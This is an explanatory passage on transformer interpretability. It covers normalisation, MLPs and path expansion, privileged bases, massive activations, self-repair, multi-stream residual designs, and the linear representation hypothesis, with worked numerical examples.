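All the modified models were overconfident, and part of the explanation resembles the example with (0, 6). GPT-2 medium has *confidence neurons* in its last MLP layer, which have large output weights but affect all the logits about equally. Replacing their values with averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. So these neurons seem to act by changing the LayerNorm scale, and an attribution that freezes the scale would miss their function.

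The 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The abstract of the conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance in these models. The evidence fits this narrower claim better, since longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap in loss and GPT-2 is old and small.

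As expected, direct logit attribution has no error in the models without LayerNorm. But *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, is no more accurate in these models than in those with LayerNorm. Its errors probably come from the other non-linear steps.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) report in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that the final normalisation has a different role from the normalisation inside the layers. They gradually removed normalisation while training models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories. Removing it inside the layers raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Without the final normalisation, the logits grew rapidly, because the models could lower their loss by making their vectors longer, which scales up all the logits. Adding a penalty on the vectors' size largely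 prevented this.

### Where path expansion stops

MLPs are a more serious limit than normalisation. In a standard transformer layer of width $d$, the four attention matrices have $4d^2$ entries in total. An MLP with $4d$ neurons has two matrices with $4d^2$ entries each, so it holds two thirds of the layer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues add that we can understand less than the remaining third without studying MLPs, because many attention heads interact with them.

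We can't follow the terms of a path expansion separately through a neuron. Suppose a neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, and one path contributes 3 to its input while another contributes −2. The total input is 1, so the neuron outputs 1. If we pass the two contributions through the neuron separately, we get 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

We can still expand the paths on either side of the neuron. In a one-layer model without normalisation, the inputs to the MLP neurons are

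$$W_1 W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_1 W_{OV}^h W_E$$

applied to the input tokens. The first term shows how much the current token excites each neuron, and the others show how much each attended token does. On the output side, $W_U W_2$ gives each neuron's effect on the logits, as in direct logit attribution. The neuron then serves as the end of one set of paths and the start of another.

This explains a prediction only if we also know what the neurons in between represent. Elhage and colleagues had little success working that out in 2021, except for neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Many researchers now replace MLP layers with transcoders for this purpose.

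The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive structure doesn't significantly help interpretability researchers. If we add a vector $v$ at one layer, every later layer responds non-linearly, so the later stream doesn't simply change by $v$. The note also points out that any network's activations are a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, if we give the latest layer a weight of one and all earlier layers zero. It concludes that methods such as steering vectors need to be justified by experiments, not by the architecture.

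That conclusion is right for interventions, but the argument understates what the sum provides. Without residual connections, an early layer can't reach a much later one directly, so there are no virtual weights between them. The note also claims that MLP layers don't write linearly, but its formula normalises the layer's output. In a pre-norm model, an MLP layer writes a linear function of its neurons' activations.

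### Special coordinates

The ideal stream has no privileged basis, since we can rotate it without changing what the model computes. In trained models, however, some coordinates have unusually large values. Tim Dettmers found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reproduced this in a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point.

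They also used a test that needs no threshold. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of a stream vector would look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a *kurtosis* (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The real streams had far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

They then considered three possible causes and ran experiments on the first two:

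- LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, through its gains and its subtraction of the mean. A version without these properties produced tails at least as heavy.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the baseline.
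- The Adam optimiser, which most developers use to train language models, scales the update of each weight separately. The authors didn't test Adam directly, but they provisionally blamed it because it was the strongest remaining source of dependence on coordinates.

Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradient for two weights stays at (10, 1), the update is roughly proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, the update follows the gradient exactly. Ordinary gradient descent follows the gradient in both coordinate systems.

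Later results support this explanation. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a model with 12 million parameters developed no privileged basis when trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. Park and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using an optimiser chosen to avoid a privileged basis, and the usual outliers did not appear.

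Models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, may have less of a privileged basis, because an idealised version of its update doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. But Muon replaces Adam only for the matrices in the hidden layers, so the embeddings could still favour some coordinates.

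### Massive activations

The most extreme outliers, called *massive activations*, occur at only a few token positions, usually including the first. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes them as 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. They occur at the same coordinates on every input, including 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2.

The coordinate numbers are arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three coordinates with the largest activations were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

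Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form and disappear. One or two early blocks (attention or MLP layers) write them into the residual stream. They persist because the stream is additive, until late blocks write nearly the opposite values. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, they appear at block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them. This is a clearer case of erasure than the hints from 2021, because the cancellation is visible in the activations and not only in the weights.

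The main source is the MLP layers, which in these models multiply two linear readings of their input. For the affected coordinates, the output is approximately

$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all of these coordinates, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

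Normalisation matters much more at positions with massive activations. Suppose one entry in a 4,096-dimensional stream is 3,000 and the others have size 1. The root mean square is then about 47 instead of 1, so every other component's contribution shrinks by a factor of about 47. The normalised vector is almost the same whatever else the stream contains, and Sun and colleagues suggest it acts as a constant the model can use.

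Attention heads use massive activations to form *attention sinks*, which are tokens that get a lot of attention regardless of their content. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend somewhere. But sinks don't require massive activations. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector reaches a length of about 3,600. In Baroni and colleagues' version without LayerNorm, it reaches only 300 to 500, yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention is 45%, compared with 55% in the original.

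Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are a side effect of the architecture or serve a purpose. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) summarises both positions. Several changes to attention reduce the activations with little loss of performance, which suggests they are a side effect, but they may regulate gradients during training. The paper also tested whether they arise because one stream has to carry both changing content and a constant signal, but giving the model two streams didn't remove them.

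The two positions are compatible if massive activations do a job that other mechanisms could also do. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that massive activations don't form when attention layers have explicit bias parameters. Their own experiments show that training settings control the size of these activations. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, limits their growth, and quadrupling it roughly halves their peak.

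In interpretability work, a few coordinates can dominate any comparison between vectors. Two vectors that share an entry of 3,000 have a cosine similarity above 0.99 even if their other 4,095 entries, each of size 1, are unrelated. Analysing the first token separately helps avoid this problem. Heimersheim did so by giving it its own normalisation constant until late in the fine-tuning.

### Self-repair

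When researchers delete a component, later components sometimes compensate, which is called *self-repair*. In the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects, Wang and colleagues found backup name-mover heads that take over when the usual name movers are disabled. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) cites McGrath and colleagues (2023) for the more general finding that models can shift a computation to other components after an intervention.

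Self-repair is one reason attribution and ablation can disagree about the same head, and normalisation is another. Suppose the embedding is (0, 1), head A writes (6, 0), and a later head B writes (1, 0). The model uses RMSNorm, and the first entry of the normalised vector is again the logit difference between "fish" and "help".

| | Final stream | Root mean square | "fish" minus "help" |
|---|---|---|---|
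| Normal run | (7, 1) | 5 | 1.4 |
| A deleted, B unchanged | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A deleted, B writes (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1.58 | 1.26 |

Head A's attribution is 6/5 = 1.2, but deleting it lowers the difference by only 0.4, because the smaller scale increases head B's contribution. If head B also doubles its output in response, the difference falls by only 0.14. Most of the apparent repair in this example comes from normalisation, and it appears even in the second row, where no component changed its output.

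A small ablation effect doesn't show that a component was inactive, because ablation measures how much the model depends on the component, while attribution measures what it supplied on this run. To isolate the response of later components, we can first subtract the component's output from the final stream and normalise again, then delete the component and rerun everything after it. The difference between the two results is the effect of that response. Deleting suspected backups together with the main component shows whether they were compensating for its loss.

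### Models with more than one stream

Some newer designs change the stream itself. *Hyper-connections*, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace it with several parallel streams. If $X$ has one row per stream, the update in *xHC* (2026) is, with slightly different symbols,

$$X^{(l+1)} = H^{(l)} X^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\, F^{(l)}\!\left(a^{(l)} X^{(l)}\right)$$

The layer $F$ reads a mixture of the streams weighted by $a$ and writes its output to each stream weighted by $b$. The matrix $H$ mixes the streams with one another. With one stream and all weights equal to one, this is the ordinary update.

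Without restrictions on $H$, repeated mixing can make signals explode or vanish. A factor of 1.1 per layer compounds to about 300 after 60 layers, and a factor of 0.9 compounds to 0.002. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) introduced *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* to prevent this. They require the entries of $H$ to be nonnegative and each row and column to sum to one.

This constraint preserves a version of the unrolled sum. Every column of $H$ sums to one, so mixing doesn't change the total of all the streams. That total is still a running sum of the layers' outputs, each multiplied by the sum of the weights in its $b$, although layers read particular mixtures of the streams rather than the total.

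Virtual weights also survive, with an extra factor. The direct connection from layer $l$ to a later layer $m$ is

$$\left(a^{(m)} H^{(m-1)} \cdots H^{(l+1)}\, b^{(l)}\right) W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$$

where the part in brackets is a single number. Suppose that, with two streams, each mixing step keeps 80% of a stream's content in place and moves 20% to the other. If one layer writes only to the first stream and another reads only from the second, the factor is 0.2 after one step and 0.32 after two. So the strength of a connection now depends on how far apart the layers are.

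*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for a language model of that name, describes a modified form of this design with four streams. The mixing weights depend on the token, so we would have to record them for each input, as with attention patterns. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume one stream and don't transfer directly. To use the logit lens, for example, we would need a rule for combining the streams before applying the unembedding. Research on how trained models use their separate streams has only recently begun, according to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026).

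Another design, *attention residuals*, replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs. The virtual weights between two layers then need a factor for how heavily the later layer weights the earlier one's output. In a small pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a version of this design cut the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9 but didn't weaken attention sinks.

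Kerce and Fox's Dual-Stream Transformer splits the residual stream in two to make models easier to interpret. The token stream starts as the embedding and receives only the attention outputs, while the context stream receives only the MLP outputs. Queries, keys and MLP layers read the sum of both streams, but values come from the token stream alone, so MLP layers can affect where heads attend but not what they move. If we freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, the token stream behaves like an attention-only transformer, and we can expand it into paths at any depth.

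In models with 23 to 29 million parameters, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. Kerce and Fox found that restricting how heads exchange information raised the loss by another 2.5% to 8%, relative to a baseline that already had two streams. Deleting the token stream in a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The model therefore needs both streams, but the token stream includes the embedding, so the larger effect of deleting it doesn't measure how much the attention outputs matter.

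## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

The linear representation hypothesis is an account of what the vectors in the residual stream represent, which the stream's additive structure doesn't determine. The hypothesis predates the transformer and began with arithmetic on word vectors. The name now refers to several different claims.

### Word analogies

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues studied the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" was close to the difference between those for "woman" and "man". If this holds in general, one vector $v$ leads from male words to female ones:

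$$\text{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \text{emb}(\text{king}) + v$$

For example, if "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3) and "king" is (5, 1), then $v$ is (0, 2) and "queen" should be near (5, 3).

Word analogies became a standard test of linear structure in word vectors. Given "a is to b as c is to what?", we subtract the vector for a from the vector for b, add the vector for c, and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly got 75% right on one such test, but less than 30% on the larger Big Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that whether we observe linear structure depends on the model, the data and the relation we test.

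The differences may have had something in common despite the low score. The test counts an answer as wrong whenever any other word is closer, so a relation can hold roughly and still fail the test.

### Sums, readings and changes

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, stated the modern version of the hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This version covers any property of the text and activations anywhere in a network, not just word pairs. Lee and colleagues credit the paper with popularising the term "linear representation hypothesis". They counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

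But the 2022 statement is ambiguous. It could be a claim about what activations are made of. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this *linear representation*. Each feature $i$ has a vector $f_i$, and an activation is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by a coefficient $z_i$ for how strongly the feature is present:

$$x = \sum_i z_i f_i$$

It could also be a claim about reading, which they call *linear accessibility*. For each feature there is a vector $r_i$ whose dot product with the activation recovers the coefficient, up to a small error:

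$$r_i \cdot x \approx z_i$$

Steering depends on another claim, that adding a multiple of some vector changes how strongly the model treats a feature as present, without changing other features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that linearly represented features are accessible because a neuron in the next layer can pick them out in one step. This doesn't always follow. Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and exactly one of them is present at a time, with a positive coefficient. We can identify the feature from the direction of the activation, so a non-linear procedure can recover both the feature and its coefficient. But an exact linear reader for (1, 0) would need a dot product of zero with both (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only the zero vector has that.

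The reverse inference also fails. Suppose a model stores a quantity $z$ as the vector $(z, z^2)$. The reader $(1, 0)$ recovers $z$ exactly, but doubling $z$ doesn't double the vector, so the activation isn't a fixed vector scaled by $z$. If the later layers use only the second entry, adding $(1, 0)$ to the activation changes the value we read for $z$ without affecting the output.

### Reading and writing directions

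Even when an activation is a sum of feature vectors and we can read every feature linearly, the direction that reads a feature usually differs from the one that writes it. Take two features with the vectors $f_1$ = (1, 0) and $f_2$ = (0.6, 0.8). With coefficients of 2 and 5, the activation is

$$x = 2\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$$

Taking the dot product with $f_1$ gives 5 for the first feature instead of 2, because the two vectors overlap and the second feature contributes 3. Taking the dot product with $r_1$ = (1, −0.75) gives the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2, because the dot product of $r_1$ with $f_1$ is 1 and with $f_2$ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The cosine similarity between $r_1$ and $f_1$ is only 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

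Adding $f_1$ to the activation raises the first coefficient by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding $r_1$ instead raises the first by about 1.56 and lowers the second by about 0.94. A researcher who trains a probe and then steers with its weights may be mistakenly using $r_1$ in place of $f_1$.

Garg and colleagues prove that the two directions can be nearly perpendicular. A small version of their construction needs four dimensions:

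| | Writes with | Reads with |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's writing vector and 0 with the other's, so both readings are exact. Yet the cosine similarity is only 0.1 between a feature's reading and writing vectors, and 0.9 between the two writing vectors. Accurate reading requires a feature's reading vector to be roughly perpendicular to the other features' writing vectors, but the writing vectors needn't be perpendicular to one another.

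This arrangement requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues also show that if both kinds of vector have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide. They apply the distinction between the two directions to *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back, and researchers have been unsure which weights give the feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues answer that a feature has two directions, neither of which is the true one.

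### Features with several dimensions

A linear representation can also have more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues cite Chris Olah's 2024 note *What Is a Linear Representation? What Is a Multidimensional Feature?* on this point. In Olah's account, linearity means that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity scales its contribution.

Suppose a model of weather reports stores the eastward and northward parts of the wind in the first two entries of a vector, and the temperature in the third. A wind of 3 east and 4 north at 20 degrees gives (3, 4, 20). If the wind doubles in strength, the vector becomes (6, 8, 20). The contributions of wind and temperature add, and the wind's contribution scales with its strength, but representing the wind takes a plane rather than a single direction.

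What counts as a counterexample depends on how we define a feature. A model that arranges the days of the week in a circle refutes the hypothesis if every feature must be a direction, but could be compatible with it if features may be planes. However, if we don't limit how many dimensions a feature can have, we could treat the whole activation as one feature, and the hypothesis would be true of any network.

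A concept can also correspond to a region. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) still represents attributes such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs" as directions, but defines a concept such as "bird" as the set of vectors that exceed each attribute's threshold along its direction.

### All features or some

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some of their features linearly, from a strong version, that they represent all of them linearly. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many linear features is only weak evidence that all features are linear, especially if researchers use methods that can find only linear ones.

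He also separated both versions from the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. For example, a network could use a single direction as a counter, as a program might, to track how often it has repeated a step. We might never guess the direction's meaning from the texts that activate it, because the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output. The strong version could then be true and the model would still be hard to interpret.

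Smith's main argument against the strong version is that knowledge can be built into how a system works without being stored explicitly anywhere. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might look up a stored rule for how knights move, or it might have circuits that together produce only legal knight moves. In the second case, the program follows the rule perfectly, but there may be no direction that represents it. A system can therefore behave competently even if the strong version is false of it. Whether language models work this way is an empirical question.

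In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. His main reason was that combining the strong version with the idea that features have single meanings leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature comes to stand for that concept. He also conceded that he had phrased the weak version loosely. He meant that researchers can often find uncontroversial examples of linear features.

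It takes only one good example to establish the weak version of the hypothesis and one good counterexample to refute the strong version. Most of the interesting questions lie between the two, such as which features are linear and how much of a model's behaviour they explain.

### Three versions and one inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis its best-known formal treatment. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguish three claims:

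- *Subspace*: the differences between the vectors in all such pairs point in the same direction.
- *Measurement*: a linear probe can read the concept's value.
- *Intervention*: adding a suitable vector changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone.

They work at the very end of the model, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for a text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding row for a token $y$. Comparing the logits of two tokens gives

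$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the differences between unembedding vectors are parallel for all male–female word pairs, one direction can be used to measure gender for every pair, which links the subspace claim to measurement. This direction can be less affected by spurious correlations than a trained probe. For example, if the French texts in a probe's training data were mostly about men, the probe might rely partly on language to predict gender.

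Intervention needs a different vector, one that makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without also making French words more likely. Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. The steering vector for gender must therefore have a positive dot product with the unembedding direction for gender and a dot product of zero with the unembedding direction for every concept causally separable from gender. In the terms used above, the unembedding directions are the readers and the steering vector is the writer.

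A vocabulary of four words shows how to find it:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (−1.6, −0.8) | queen (0.4, −0.8) |
| French | roi (−0.4, 0.8) | reine (1.6, 0.8) |

Both gender differences are (2, 0) and both language differences are (1.2, 1.6), so the subspace claim holds exactly. Steering with the gender direction (1, 0) raises the logit of "queen" by 2 relative to "king", but it also raises the logit of "roi" by 1.2 relative to "king", so the text becomes more French as well as more female.

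The *covariance matrix* of the word vectors describes how much their entries vary and how far they vary together. Here, the matrix and its inverse are

$$\text{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{bmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by the inverse gives (1, −0.75). Adding this vector to the final vector still raises "queen" by 2 relative to "king", but leaves "roi" unchanged relative to "king" (1.2 − 1.2 = 0).

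Park and colleagues turn this recipe into a new way of measuring angles. An *inner product* is a generalised dot product. Their *causal inner product* is any inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and the version they use is

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^{\top}\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

In the example, gender and language have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.6, but their causal inner product is zero. We can change coordinates so that the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product. A concept's reading and writing directions are then the same, and in this sense the causal inner product unifies the three claims.

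The recipe works in the example because gender and language are uncorrelated in the vocabulary, with one male and one female word in each language. Park and colleagues assume this holds in general for a word picked at random from the vocabulary. Even then, many inner products meet their definition. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them and take the simplest.

### What the tests on LLaMA-2 found

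Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Twenty-two came from BATS, the analogy set on which GloVe had done badly. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the two words' vectors aligned with it. For 26 of the concepts, real pairs aligned much better than random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

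This test is easier than completing analogies because a difference only has to align better than chance, not lead to exactly the right word. The result is therefore compatible with GloVe's low score. It supports the claim that differences tend to share a direction, even if they don't match closely.

The French-to-Spanish direction in the unembedding also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction didn't. To test steering, Park and colleagues gave the model texts such as "Long live the", for which its top prediction was "king". As they added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the top prediction and "king" dropped out of the top five. The vector had little effect on whether the model preferred "King" to "king".

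All of this concerns the last vector before the unembedding. Park and colleagues say they don't address the middle layers, where most interpretability research takes place. Lee and colleagues point out an unexplained mismatch between the theorems, which are about the final layer, and experiments, in which linear probes and steering vectors tend to work best in the middle of the network.

### Does the orthogonality mean anything?

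Most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that this pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

The first part of the objection is that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The second part is that using the inverse covariance *whitens* the vectors, which means it rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction. Raw word vectors often share a few directions of large variation, which makes even unrelated differences between them overlap. Whitening shrinks those directions, so it pushes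 arbitrary vectors towards right angles whether or not the concepts are causally separable.

Park and colleagues also found exceptions that looked meaningful. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did pairs of languages, but these groups share words. For example, the changes from "walk" to "walks" and from "walk" to "walking" both subtract the vector for "walk". If the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the model has learned nothing systematic about verbs.

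Lee and colleagues describe a later result as a response to the objection. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to properties with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. The extended theory predicts that the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and the paper found that the cosine between the two was close to zero. The cosine was not close to zero when a random vector replaced the vector for "animal".

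Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to "mammal", so subtracting it from "mammal" leaves a difference that can't be perpendicular to the random vector. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine between the random vector and the difference is about −0.71 whatever the model has learned. The result for the real category shows something more, that the "mammal" vector extends as far in the "animal" direction as the "animal" vector itself. But mammals are animals, so the words used to estimate the two vectors overlap, and we would expect some of this agreement anyway.

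The objection means that near-perpendicularity is not evidence that a model organises concepts by causal separability. It weakens the other results much less, because the equation that links word differences to probabilities is exact, the alignment of real word pairs was compared with that of random pairs, and the shift from "king" to "queen" is a change in the model's output.

### A version that could turn out false

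In a September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues argue that most uses of the hypothesis can't be tested. Researchers usually rely on the weak version, which no failure can refute, because one can always say the feature wasn't one of the "some". Evidence for one feature also isn't evidence for another, even when both have the same name. For example, one study of "gender" changed "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses.

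They propose to test one specific claim at a time. A researcher has to name the model $M$, the location $l$ in the network, the feature $f$ and the distribution of texts $D$. The model represents the feature linearly at that location if some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\text{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\text{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation, $y_f(x)$ is the feature's true value, $\ell_f$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is the error we tolerate. For example, one might claim that a linear probe on layer 16 of a particular model distinguishes French from Spanish Wikipedia passages with at most 1% errors. That claim could easily be false.

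Whether a feature appears to be represented linearly can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for whether it holds the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99% accuracy.

The formula covers only what Lee and colleagues call the *formation* of a representation. To establish its *use*, which is a separate claim, a researcher has to specify an intervention on the activation and show that the model's output changes as it would if the feature had a different value. The vector $(z, z^2)$ passes the formation test with the reader (1, 0), but that representation fails the use test if later layers do not use the first entry.

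This definition is more precise but less general. It splits the hypothesis into many small claims, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain why some of them hold and others don't. The researcher must also choose $\varepsilon$, and should do so before looking at the results.

### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true?

In a paper that also appeared in September 2026, Yao and colleagues add that researchers should state which changes of coordinates they count as mere changes of description, a requirement the survey leaves out. A *group* is a set of such changes that includes the inverse of each one and the combination of any two, and its *action* is how those changes transform the vectors.

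We can use the earlier example with $f_1$ = (1, 0), $f_2$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (5, 4). Change coordinates by subtracting 0.75 times the second entry from the first:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $f_2$ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Activation | (5, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Reader of $f_1$ | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |

The activation is still twice $f_1$ plus five times $f_2$, and the reader of $f_1$ still gives 2. But the two feature vectors are now perpendicular, and the reader of $f_1$ now equals $f_1$. So this change preserves the sum and the readings, but angles depend on the coordinates.

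If a matrix $A$ transforms the activations, a feature vector $v$ that we add becomes $Av$, while a probe $r$ becomes $A^{-\top}r$. The probe changes differently because it has to compensate for the change in the feature vectors so that its output stays the same. Computers store both as lists of the same length, so it is easy to compare them by cosine similarity or use one in place of the other, but Yao and colleagues show that doing so requires an extra assumption about which inner product is the right one.

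The larger the group of permitted changes, the fewer statements survive:

| Permitted changes | What survives |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with a shift | Which directions span a subspace, what a probe with a constant term can read |
| Rotations and uniform rescaling, with a shift | Also the angles between feature directions |
| Rotations with a shift | Also the lengths of feature vectors |

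The researcher can't simply choose the smallest group, because a claim about what the model computes has to hold under every change that leaves the outputs the same. This applies to the final vector as well as to the keys of an attention head. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, we can double one gain in the last normalisation and halve the matching column of the unembedding. This changes the angles between final vectors without changing the logits.

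Yao and colleagues find that studies often switch between descriptions without saying so. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, found a direction for refusal by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They added this vector to activations, where its length matters, and removed its direction from activations, where only the line it lies on matters. Both interventions worked, but they involve different mathematical objects, so the claim that a single direction controls refusal is stronger than either experiment alone supports.

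Yao and colleagues use the dispute over whitening to answer the possible objection that this merely relabels familiar assumptions. Once Park and colleagues had stated their inner product, critics could ask the answerable question of whether that particular choice creates the orthogonality.

Some linear properties may not depend on the choice of model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a 2024 theorem about models that all assign the same probability to any given text. Under certain conditions, these properties hold either in all such models or in none.

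The survey's formula for formation does well by Yao and colleagues' standard. If an invertible map $A$ changes the activations, replacing $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ gives the same predictions, so the claim holds under every map in the table's largest group. In practice, training a probe can reintroduce a dependence on coordinates, because researchers often penalise large weights to avoid overfitting, and which weights are large depends on the coordinates. Two versions of a model with identical outputs could then yield probes with different accuracy, even though equally good linear probes exist for both.

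## Why would training produce linear representations?

The additive structure of the residual stream doesn't require features to be directions, so if trained models represent many features that way, there must be another cause. Researchers have looked for it in how layers read the stream, in the output layer, in gradient descent and in the statistics of text.

### Directions are cheap to read

Every component starts by multiplying the stream vector by a matrix, so a neuron can read a feature stored along a direction with a single row of weights. In the earlier example, the model marks questions by length instead, using vectors of length 3 for questions and length 1 for statements, pointing anywhere in the plane. No single row can read this feature, but four neurons can do so by computing $\max(0, x)$, $\max(0, -x)$, $\max(0, y)$ and $\max(0, -y)$ for a vector $(x, y)$. Their sum is $|x| +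 |y|$, which lies between 1 and 1.42 for statements and between 3 and 4.25 for questions, so a threshold of 2 separates them. If the model had stored the feature along a direction, it would not have needed the four neurons or the extra layer.

This makes linear representations plausible, but it doesn't prove that training produces them. Training rewards good predictions, not using fewer neurons, and four neurons are a small fraction of a layer that has thousands. The layer that writes the feature may also need extra computation to put it in linear form. The idea that networks favor information they can retrieve with little computation is largely speculative, according to Lee and colleagues, who trace it to a 2023 note by Henighan and Olah.

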